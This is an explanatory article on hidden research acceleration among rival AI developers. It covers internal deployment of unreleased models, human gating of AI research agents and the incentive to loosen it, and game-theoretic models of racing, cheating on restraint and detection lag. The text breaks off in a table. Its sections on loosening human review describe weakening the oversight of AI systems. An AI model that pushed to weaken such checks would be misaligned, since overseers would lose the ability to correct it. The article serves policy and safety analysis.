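# Hidden research acceleration and strategic uncertainty among rival AI developers

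## Internal use of unreleased models and what rivals can see

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies use their own models heavily, often months before customers can buy them. Part of that use is for AI research, where the models help write code, run experiments and prepare data for their successors. If this makes research faster, the developer moves ahead of its rivals, who find out late or not at all. Such a speed-up is called hidden research acceleration. Rivals have to decide how fast to go, and how closely to check their own AI systems, without knowing how far along other developers are.

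### Internal deployment

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think this is too narrow because it excludes models that a company sells to the public but also uses internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure. Their wider definition is more useful here, because rivals can at least test a model that is on sale but cannot see how its developer uses it internally. Under this definition, internal deployment means a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, often before or without any public release. An unreleased model is one that is finished enough for staff to use but not available to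 outsiders.

Customers do not necessarily get the same system as a developer's own staff. Stix and colleagues expect that internal versions may run with weaker safeguards, since safeguards often reduce capability, and may have access to company code, computing clusters and unpublished research. They admit that this is speculative, because companies publish almost nothing about the permissions they grant. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists similar differences, namely a different configuration, privileged access and higher-stakes uses. A rival that pays for the public model may therefore get a much weaker research tool than the developer has.

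The most obvious reason to use a model internally before release is testing. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal safety testing and refinement. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep a model internal. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that does part of their work could be worth more to a developer as a research tool than as a product. Selling it would also give competitors the same tool. Stix and colleagues predict that income from selling access may become small compared with the gains from internal use, and that companies may cut back their public releases. But companies still have a reason to sell access, since sales help pay for the computing power that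 research requires.

Fear that models are unsafe has recently become a reason not to release them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

### How a model helps to build its successor

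Stix and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop in which a model works with human researchers to develop a more capable model, which the company then uses as a better researcher. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI help speeds up a developer's own research, compared with the same staff and computing power without AI. At a factor of two, a year's research takes six months.

People are still involved at many points in the development loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the company's history into stages. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Coding agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, then began to edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic gives the year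 only as "20XX" for the stage in which Claude continuously improves future versions of itself.

AI agents can write most of a company's code without doing most of its research. Anthropic compares the progress of its agents to a career, in which a junior employee carries out a task someone else specified, an experienced one receives a goal and designs the approach, and a senior one decides which problems deserve attention. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By the company's own description, people at OpenAI still choose the problems. The announcement rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and outsiders have little other evidence by which to judge it. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),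 concludes that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

The loop may not get faster with each round, because easy improvements may run out or a shortage of chips may delay experiments. But secrecy matters even if the loop doesn't keep accelerating, since a constant speed-up also opens a gap if rivals cannot see it.

### Human gating

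Human gating requires a person to check or approve a step before an AI system continues its research. To see where these checks can occur in a simplified research cycle, suppose a developer wants to know whether removing duplicate web pages from its training data makes a model better at mathematics.

1. Idea: the AI system proposes several changes to the data, and a researcher picks this one as worth testing.
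2. Code: the system writes the filter, and an engineer reads the code and approves it before it enters the company's codebase.
3. Experiment: the system prepares two small training runs, one with the filter and one without, and a team leader approves the computing time.
4. Review: the system collects the scores and drafts a conclusion, and a researcher checks that the comparison was fair and the gain is real.
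5. Next run: a person decides whether the filter goes into the next large training run, the one that will produce the successor model.

Companies presumably differ in which steps require human approval. Outsiders know most about the approval of code, and Stix and colleagues described approval by a human engineer as best practice in 2025. They also described the same process without any human approval, in which AI systems work together to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and merge the results into the codebase.

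Loosening means requiring less human review and approval, and it can happen gradually. An engineer might read a sample of the code instead of all of it, or the system might get permission to start any experiment below a certain cost. A system that used to stop every hour might now work through the night before anyone checks it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other facts, how long AI systems usually run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. These two disclosures would capture much of the loosening.

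The incentive to loosen approval requirements grows as AI systems get faster. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with eight days of work and two days of waiting for approvals. If an AI system does the work ten times as fast, the work takes 0.8 days, but the approvals still take two. The cycle now lasts 2.8 days, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast, and approvals take up about 70% of the time. Cutting approvals to one day would shorten the cycle to 1.8 days, making research about 5.6 times as fast as it was originally.

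Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law when speeding up one part of a process leaves the remaining parts as the limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026) reports that human code review is now the constraint at Anthropic. Even a developer with no competitors would be tempted to loosen checks that slow it down, so when a company does loosen them, it is hard to tell how much fear of a rival contributed.

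### Lead and hidden lag

A developer's lead is how far its best model, released or not, is ahead of a rival's, measured in months of progress at the pace a developer achieves without AI help. The hidden lag is the time from a model's first internal use until rivals can observe its capability. Release usually ends the lag, but a company can end it sooner by publishing test results, as Anthropic did for its Mythos model.

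In a hypothetical case, two developers, A and B, are level on 1 January and each make one month of progress per month. A then starts using an unreleased model that doubles the speed of its research. A tells nobody, and at the end of April it releases a model that reflects all of its progress.

| End of | A's progress (months) | B's progress (months) | A's lead (months) | Lead B can see (months) |
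|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| February | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| March | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| April (release) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A has done eight months of research in four, so it has gained four extra months of progress, which B sees all at once. In general, the extra progress is (*s* − 1) × *L*, where *s* is the research acceleration and *L* is the number of hidden months. An acceleration of 1.5 hidden for four months would yield two extra months, and an acceleration of 2 hidden for six months would yield six.

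In reality, B might learn less than this example suggests. If A releases a model in April that its staff have used since January, B learns what tool A had but must still guess what A has built with it.

B may also have sped up in secret. Suppose it too doubled its speed in January. By the end of April, A and B have each made eight months of progress, but neither knows they are level. A will think it is four months ahead if it assumes B has worked at the ordinary speed, and four months behind if it fears B has tripled its speed. Until one of them releases something, the public evidence fits both beliefs equally well.

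### What a rival does not know

In March, A has a real lead that B cannot see. Does this uncertainty push B to loosen its human gating before it has any evidence that A has sped up? Does secrecy also make the lead hard for A to use, since nobody can respond to an advantage they cannot see?

The answers depend on what B does not know. It does not know A's capability (what A's best model can do), A's conduct (above all, how much human gating A keeps), or its own rank (whether it is ahead of A or behind).

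B can learn about A's capability without learning much about its conduct, and vice versa. B can infer from the April release that A's capability has jumped, but the cause could be looser gating, more chips or one good idea, and B cannot easily determine which by testing the finished model. Conversely, an outside assessor could confirm to B that A's engineers still review all its code, without disclosing any of A's test scores.

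Unlike the others, rank depends on B's own strength as well as A's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to build the first AI, remarks that organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build or which routes lead there, so they are in effect ignorant of their own ability to build it. Today's developers are better placed to judge their ability because they can test their existing models, but they cannot yet test the model their next training run will produce.

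Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the same division into unknown, private and public capability. Teams know their rank when capability is public but can only estimate it when capability is private. The division does not cover uncertainty about a rival's conduct, such as whether it has stopped reviewing code.

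There are three competing views of how secrecy affects rivals. The first is that developers who cannot see each other loosen their checks in advance, because each has to allow for a rival that is already speeding up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a related result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where mutual restraint in a game between two firms is harder to sustain when internal capability stays hidden for a fixed time. Armstrong and colleagues represent the opposite view, that knowing where a rival stands is more dangerous. In their model, the risk of disaster generally rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The third view is that a hidden lead is hard for the leading developer to use, because the lead cannot win customers, discourage a competitor or help in negotiations until somebody outside the company believes it exists.

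## Why a hidden lag tempts developers to break mutual restraint

Two developers may both prefer to slow down and still keep going at full speed, because each would gain by speeding up while the other holds back. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a joint statement that, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, describes pressure on every company and every country not to slow down alone. If a developer can speed up for months before anyone notices, it gains more by doing so, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

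Fudenberg and Koh model this argument mathematically in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They look for conditions under which two profit-seeking firms would choose pacing over racing without a government forcing them to. Racing means developing as fast as possible whatever the risk, and pacing means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

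Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Capability is the sum of past development, so a firm that races for three months gains three months of capability. Safety, which covers alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1/2, it takes two months of safety progress to match one month of racing.

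There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a rate called the hazard, which may rise the further the firm is above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because a model above the threshold stays risky until safety catches up.

The firms in the model fear a disaster only because it would permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

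A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains a tenth of a unit of capability raises its own profit by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. The firms also discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) with no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times the current rate of profit. If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ) times the current rate of profit.

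Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2 in one illustration. Pacing is then worth 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). The two are equal when the hazard λ is 0.5, and at any higher hazard both firms would be better off pacing.

### Low, intermediate and high risk

This does not mean they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone. Their main theorem divides the possibilities by the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise as the frontier moves away from safety. The two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, or 0.5 and 1 with the numbers above.

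Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from a level start never falls behind its rival, so whatever the rival does, the firm faces the same risk as if both raced and earns at least as much. Because it would earn less if both paced, neither firm would stick to pacing.

Risk is "low" here only relative to the profits at stake. At a constant hazard of 0.4, two racing firms have about a one in three chance of disaster within the first unit of time, and disaster is certain eventually. They race anyway because the growth in profits outweighs the profits they expect to lose.

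When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so whether it is sensible to slow down depends on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the safety threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows down to the speed of safety, the follower catches up. If the follower then paces too, both firms are safe permanently. But if the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety, and slowing down is worth 0.3396 to it, against 0.3448 for racing from the beginning.

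Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. A leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows down, because the risk it avoids outweighs the part of its lead it loses.

Faster safety work lowers both boundaries. If *g* rises from 1/2 to 3/4, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because firms can then pace at nearly full speed and have less to gain from racing. If the frontier starts far above safety, a leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing, even in the range where pacing is an equilibrium.

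### Racing unseen for a fixed time

So far, each firm sees immediately what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay. A developer keeps a model internal for a fixed time *L* before deploying it, and until then the model earns nothing, adds no risk and is invisible to the rival. *L* is both the hidden lag and the detection delay, the time a developer needs to learn that a rival has changed its conduct. Each firm knows its own current capability and its rival's from *L* ago. Both start out level and pacing, and both know this.

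Suppose the lag is four months, *g* is 1/2, and developer A decides to break restraint on 1 January.

1. From January to April, A races. Its rival B keeps pacing, since everything B can see dates from before January.
2. By the end of April, A's internal models have gained four months of capability and B's have gained two. Profits and risk are still what they would have been if A had kept pacing.
3. In May, A starts to deploy what it has built since January. Its products pull ahead, its profits rise, and the frontier moves above the safety threshold. B now sees that A has broken restraint and begins to race.
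4. B's faster work does not reach the market until September, because its models also take four months to deploy. By then A's products are two months ahead. Both firms now develop at the same top speed, so A stays two months ahead until disaster strikes.

In general, the cheater gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that its rival can never close, but it gives up a future without risk and enters an endless race. The lead is too small to justify that trade when the lag is short, but it grows with the lag.

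A holds back because B paces only as long as A has visibly paced, and races forever once A has not. This deters A only if A believes that B would really race, even though racing would add to a danger B also faces. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is B's best reply at intermediate risk, whatever A may have built since the last model B saw. Each unit of capability that B gives up lowers the logarithm of its profit by α, while the risk it avoids is worth at most the highest hazard divided by (1 − *g*) on the same scale. At a constant hazard of 0.7, the loss is 2 and the gain is at most 1.4.

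The effect of the lag, which Fudenberg and Koh state as their Proposition 4, depends on the level of risk:

- At low risk, firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. They would race even if they could see everything, so secrecy is not to blame.
- At intermediate risk, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than a cutoff, *L*\*. If models stay hidden for longer, each firm would gain by cheating.
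- At high risk, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is. Each firm prefers to pace against a pacing rival even if the rival would never react, so neither has to be able to see the other.

Secrecy therefore determines the outcome only at intermediate risk. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so even when a short lag makes restraint possible, two firms that each expect the other to race will still race.

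### How long a lag restraint can survive

The following calculation is this reference's own. It applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating to the simplest case, a hazard λ that is the same at any distance above safety. Let

- *k*₁ = *r* − α + β*g* + λ
- *k*₂ = *r* − α + β + λ
- *x* = exp(−*k*₁*L*)

The value of *k*₁ is the rate at which the cheater's expected profits shrink, after discounting and the risk of disaster, while its rival still paces. The value of *k*₂ is the same rate once both firms race. Cheating is then worth

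(1 − *x*)/*k*₁ + *x*/*k*₂.

This is a weighted average of two values. A race the rival never answers is worth 1/*k*₁, and one it answers immediately is worth 1/*k*₂. With no lag, *x* is 1 and the average equals 1/*k*₂. As the lag gets longer, *x* falls and the average rises towards 1/*k*₁.

With the earlier numbers, *k*₁ is 1.5 + λ, *k*₂ is 2 + λ, and pacing is worth 0.4. At a hazard λ of 0.7, *k*₁ is 2.2 and *k*₂ is 2.7, so an unanswered race is worth 0.455 and an answered one 0.370. Their weighted average equals the value of pacing when *x*, the weight on the answered race, is 0.648, which corresponds to a lag of 0.197. At a hazard of 0.9, the two races are worth 0.417 and 0.345, and their average equals the value of pacing when *x* is 0.232, which corresponds to a lag of 0.609.

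| Hazard λ | Race answered at once | Race never answered | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | any |

At a hazard of 0.7, cheating with a lag of 0.1 would be worth 0.387, slightly less than pacing. With a lag of 0.5, it would be worth 0.427, about 7% more than pacing. Once the hazard reaches 1, cheating is worth no more than pacing however long the lag lasts, even if the rival never responds.

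These are units of time in the model and do not translate directly into months. If one unit were a year, the longest lag would be about ten weeks at a hazard of 0.7 and a little over seven months at 0.9. But a discount rate of 3 a year would mean that firms value a profit one year away at only 5% of the same profit today, far less than any normal business would. Fudenberg and Koh chose the parameters as an illustration and did not estimate them from real companies, so the table is useful for the direction and relative size of the effects.

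It also shows that the tolerable lag triples between hazards of 0.7 and 0.9. Two developers who disagree modestly about how dangerous their models are could therefore disagree about whether an agreement to pace would hold.

Developers can shorten the lag, for example by using embedded evaluators, as Fudenberg and Koh mention. Faster safety work would also help, because it reduces the lead from a given lag and makes pacing itself more profitable. At a hazard of 0.7, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 extends the longest tolerable lag from 0.20 to 0.55.

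### If unreleased models speed up research

The model leaves out research acceleration, which is the main reason to worry about hidden progress. A hidden AI system has no effect until its developer deploys it, and every developer has the same top speed of 1, whatever systems it has internally. The lag only delays what the rival sees.

Acceleration would increase the cheater's lead in the worked example. Suppose the cheater uses its unreleased models as researchers, and its research runs at *v* times the ordinary top speed while it is hidden. Once the rival finds out, both firms race at the ordinary top speed. The lead is then *L*(*v* − *g*) instead of *L*(1 − *g*). With a lag of four months, *g* = 1/2 and *v* = 2, the cheater ends up six months ahead instead of two.

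In the formula, *k*₁ becomes *r* − α*v* + β*g* + λ, and the rest stays the same. The longest lag at which cheating is not worthwhile then shrinks quickly.

| Speed of hidden research | Longest lag at λ = 0.7 | Longest lag at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the original model) | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

At a hazard of 0.7, even an acceleration of 1.2 halves the tolerable lag. If a unit of time were a year, an acceleration of 2 would cut that lag from about ten weeks to less than two.

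Acceleration also raises the hazard needed for pacing to survive any lag, from (1 − *g*)α in the original model to (*v* − *g*)α in this extension. At *v* = 1.5, it doubles from 1 to 2. Some dangers that would deter a firm from cheating at ordinary speed would no longer do so if cheating brought a much larger lead.

The extension probably still understates the effect, because it gives the cheater a fixed speed-up that ends when the rival finds out. If research gets faster as internal models improve, the speed-up grows during the hidden period, and the cheater keeps an advantage in research afterwards. However, the calculation assumes that the hazard does not depend on distance. If it rose steeply with distance, a faster cheater would reach more dangerous levels sooner, which would deter cheating somewhat.

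*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier development. The model covers a range of capability from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up as capability rises, so with the same computing power a country does research ten times as fast at the top of the range as at the bottom. A country at full speed crosses the range in 18 months, and the second half takes only about three of them. By Gan's equation, the first three months cover only about 4% of the range. A three-month lag would therefore hide very little progress at the start of the 18 months and about half of all the progress at the end.

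Gan also shows that a fixed detection delay can become more dangerous during a pause. Computing power keeps growing while both countries hold their capability still, so a country that secretly resumes can go faster the later it starts. In the main example, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to reach the leader's paused capability if it cheats at the start of the pause. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two. A leader that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore notice in time if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

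Rivals of similar strength have even less time. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The leading AI companies may be closer to this case than to the case of a weak follower.

Gan's figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, rather than from measurements. Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen frontier is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frontier while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the top of the range first after it restarts. If only reaching the top first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a more ordinary reason to want a temporary lead, because they earn more profit each day they are ahead.

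How much this matters for real companies depends on how large the acceleration is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much that would accelerate AI capabilities.

### If hidden models are already dangerous

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that an AI model brings no risk until its developer deploys it. To pace, a firm only has to keep its deployed model on the safety threshold, so its internal model is ahead of safety by *gL*. With a lag of four months and *g* = 1/2, a pacing firm's internal model is two months ahead of safety, and Fudenberg and Koh treat it as harmless.

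A recent breach contradicts this assumption. The Decoder reports, based on OpenAI's account, that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was breached while OpenAI was internally evaluating two models. One was a more capable system that OpenAI had not yet released. An unreleased model can therefore harm people outside the company that built it.

Hidden risk would make cheating less attractive. If pacing means keeping the internal model at the threshold, and an internal model above the threshold carries the full hazard from the day it exists, a firm that cheats faces the danger throughout the hidden period, before it earns anything from its lead. At a hazard of 0.7, in the example without acceleration, cheating is worth 0.370 with no lag, 0.359 with a lag of 0.2 and 0.336 with a lag of 0.5. It never reaches the 0.4 that pacing is worth, so a longer lag no longer tempts a firm to cheat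 in this example.

When the two changes are combined, the result depends on how fast hidden research runs. With a lag of 0.2 and the full hazard from the start, cheating is worth 0.395 if hidden research runs at 1.5 times the ordinary top speed, slightly less than pacing. At twice the ordinary top speed, cheating is worth 0.439, again more than pacing. So the temptation depends on whether unreleased models add more speed than danger, and on whether the developer recognises the danger. A company that wrongly believes its internal models are safe would behave like the firms in the original model.

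The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk. A firm that paces faithfully is unknowingly exposed to its rival's hidden model, so it cannot consider that risk when deciding whether to keep pacing.

### How long the punishment lasts

B's threat to race forever works because the game has no end. Real developers may think the contest will end in a few years, when somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

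RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which two states repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives. As AGI seems closer, detection deters cheating less because little time is left to punish it. The same hidden lag of a few months would therefore be more tempting near the end than at the beginning. Fudenberg and Koh's fixed cutoff cannot capture this change in temptation.

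The RAND model supports their finding about high risk. A state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe it might cause has a reason not to cheat, even if no one is watching. But RAND finds that this fear deters only some cheating, and that a state that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if others can detect the cheating. In both models, secrecy can do the most harm when the danger is real but the prize is large enough to weigh against it.

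### Temptation without mistaken beliefs

The result about lags in Fudenberg and Koh's model holds even though neither firm is mistaken. Both know the hazard, each other's profits, and that they start level. When pacing is an equilibrium, each correctly believes that the other is pacing. When the lag is too long, both can work out in advance that cheating would pay, so they fail to agree on restraint, and neither is surprised by the secret race that follows.

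This temptation is different from loosening checks for fear that a rival has already sped up, because that fear may be mistaken. Fudenberg and Koh do not model such fears, so their result is not evidence that developers overestimate their rivals or react to false alarms. Their model does not include human review either. A developer could speed up by loosening that review or by moving computing power from products to research.

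In the model, detection is also perfect once the lag is over, because capability depends only on past speed. When B sees A's models from January, it knows exactly how fast A was working then. In reality, B would have to decide whether to start a race based on a jump it cannot explain, and A would have to worry that an honest success might look like cheating.

A developer might also doubt that its rival would ever slow down, no matter how well they could observe each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that doubt in a separate model where news of a rival's decision to stop arrives after a random delay.

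## Why distrust and slow detection can start a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's fixed-lag model, restraint fails because each firm would gain by cheating. Restraint can also fail between two developers who both want to keep their checks and have kept them so far, if one merely suspects that the other has already loosened its own.

### How a false rumour can end restraint

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to keep or loosen human gating, and neither can see the other's choice. The payoffs in this table are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

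| | B keeps gating | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps gating | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A loosens | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both keep gating, earning 4 each. If only one loosens its checks, it gets ahead but takes more risk and earns 3, while the other falls behind and earns nothing. If both loosen, neither gets ahead, both have weaker checks, and each earns 2.

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B keeping its gating. Keeping gating is worth 4*q* to A, and loosening is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. A therefore keeps gating only if *q* is at least 2/3.

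At first A thinks there is an 80% chance that B keeps its checks. Keeping its own checks is worth 3.2 to A and loosening them is worth 2.8, so A keeps them. Then A hears a rumour that B's AI systems now start experiments without approval. Suppose such a rumour is three times as likely to spread if B has loosened its checks as if it has not. The odds that B keeps its checks fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of about 57%. Keeping is now worth 2.29 to A and loosening 2.57, so A loosens, even though B has changed nothing and A still thinks B is probably keeping its checks.

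B knows the rumour is false, but its best choice depends on what A does. If B thinks there is more than a one in three chance that A has heard the rumour and acted on it, B loosens too, which makes the rumour true.

A rumour does less damage the more A trusted B beforehand. If A had started at 90%, the same rumour would have left it at 75%, and A would have kept gating. Quiet periods also build trust. Suppose the rumour has a 30% chance of going around in any quarter if B has loosened and a 10% chance if it has not. After two quarters without a rumour, A's belief rises from 80% to 87%. A rumour in the third quarter would then lower it only to 69%, and A would still keep gating. So a false rumour ends restraint only if it comes in the first two quarters, and the chance of that is 19%. This assumes that B chose its conduct once, at the start. If B could loosen at any time, past silence would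 reassure A less.

This argument depends on loosening alone having a lower payoff than mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, disputes the common view that each side in the AI race does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. If the payoff for loosening alone were 5 instead of 3, the game above would be a prisoner's dilemma, and A would loosen even if it were certain that B had not, so a rumour would make no difference.

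Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. States that put survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other.

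Public statements by AI executives fit this description. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, when asked, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a race, so these statements do not show that either company would keep to a pause if it could secretly break it.

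### Stopping for good when news is slow

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a game in which two firms each decide only when to stop developing. Both advance at the same speed until they stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cannot restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A stopped firm keeps earning from the technology it already has, but its rival's further progress reduces those earnings. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped.

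If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a limit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier, the level of the more advanced firm, always ends up between two points:

- The lower point is where a monopolist would stop.
- The upper point is where a firm would stop if it believed that its rival would never advance beyond its current level.

To see why firms do not go past the upper point, suppose both reach it and A stops. B sees this immediately, and A's technology is now frozen, so B's best choice is to stop too. A knows this in advance, so it is not afraid to stop first.

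For example, suppose each unit of technology raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. The hazard starts at 0.25 and doubles with each unit. A firm whose rival is frozen stops when the hazard reaches 0.5, after one unit. A monopolist would stop at the same point here, so both firms stop after exactly one unit. But both would do better to stop at the start, because when they advance together their profits grow at a rate of only 0.25, and the hazard is already that high. Perfect observation therefore limits the race but doesn't prevent it.

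Fudenberg and Koh then assume that when A stops, B finds out only after a random delay. Until then, B cannot tell whether A is still racing or has just stopped. Meanwhile, A's profits shrink as B advances, and the danger continues.

In their main illustration, the effects on profit are the same as above, the hazard is constant at 1, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. The values below are multiples of a firm's current profit:

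- If both firms stop now, each gets 10.
- If both race until disaster, each gets 1.18.
- If a firm stops and its rival never finds out, the firm that stopped gets 0.74.

If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly enough, stopping first is worth less than racing. Each firm then races because it expects the other to keep racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. Neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. This is one equilibrium, but others in which both firms stop still exist.

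However, with these numbers, endless racing sustains itself only if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, and at a hazard of 1 a disaster would almost certainly come before then. Even with an average delay of 5 units, stopping first is worth 1.94, compared with 1.18 for racing. The news then has only a one in six chance of arriving before disaster, but stopping together is worth so much that stopping first is still the better choice.

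The result depends heavily on how impatient the firms are. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the slowest rate of news that rules out an endless race is *r*α/(λ − α + β), with the same symbols as in their fixed-lag model. Raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 1 cuts the longest tolerable average delay from 15 units to 1.5. A higher hazard allows slower news.

Even when news is fast enough to rule out an endless race, the firms don't stop immediately. Each wants the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second ends up with the better technology. Both therefore hold out past the upper point, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

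### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if it had good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In practice, this could be a company whose leaders dismiss the danger or whose government would not let it stop. In the model, trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational, and both firms start with the same trust.

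If trust is too low, two rational firms race until disaster, even though both would have stopped had they known each other's type. In the illustration above, with news taking two units on average, there are three zones:

- When trust is below about 9%, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- When trust is between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop immediately, but they may also race forever.
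- When trust is above about 17%, stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise race. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this is limited and falls as trust rises. At 50% trust it is at most 4%.

A rumour could move firms from the highest zone to the lowest. Suppose each firm starts with 20% trust in the other, then hears a rumour that is three times as likely to arise if the other would never stop as if it would. Trust falls to about 8%, and an endless race becomes the only equilibrium.

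Faster news eventually helps, but it can make things worse at first, because there are two ways to stop. Rational firms can stop at the same moment without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow once it hears the news.

When each firm can learn sooner whether its rival has stopped, stopping together is harder to sustain. Each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if that proof arrives sooner. But if both wait, neither stops and no proof arrives. Faster detection does help a firm that stops first, because a rational rival then joins it sooner.

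Suppose trust is about 8%, so the odds are 11 to 1 that the rival never stops. A firm that stops next to such a rival gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. To be worth the risk, stopping must gain the firm at least 4.8 (11 × 0.44) if the rival is rational. The table gives the gain against a rational rival for each way of stopping, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average delay of news | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first | What happens at 8% trust |
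|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.2 | Stopping together is possible, and so is an endless race |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | Stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise race |

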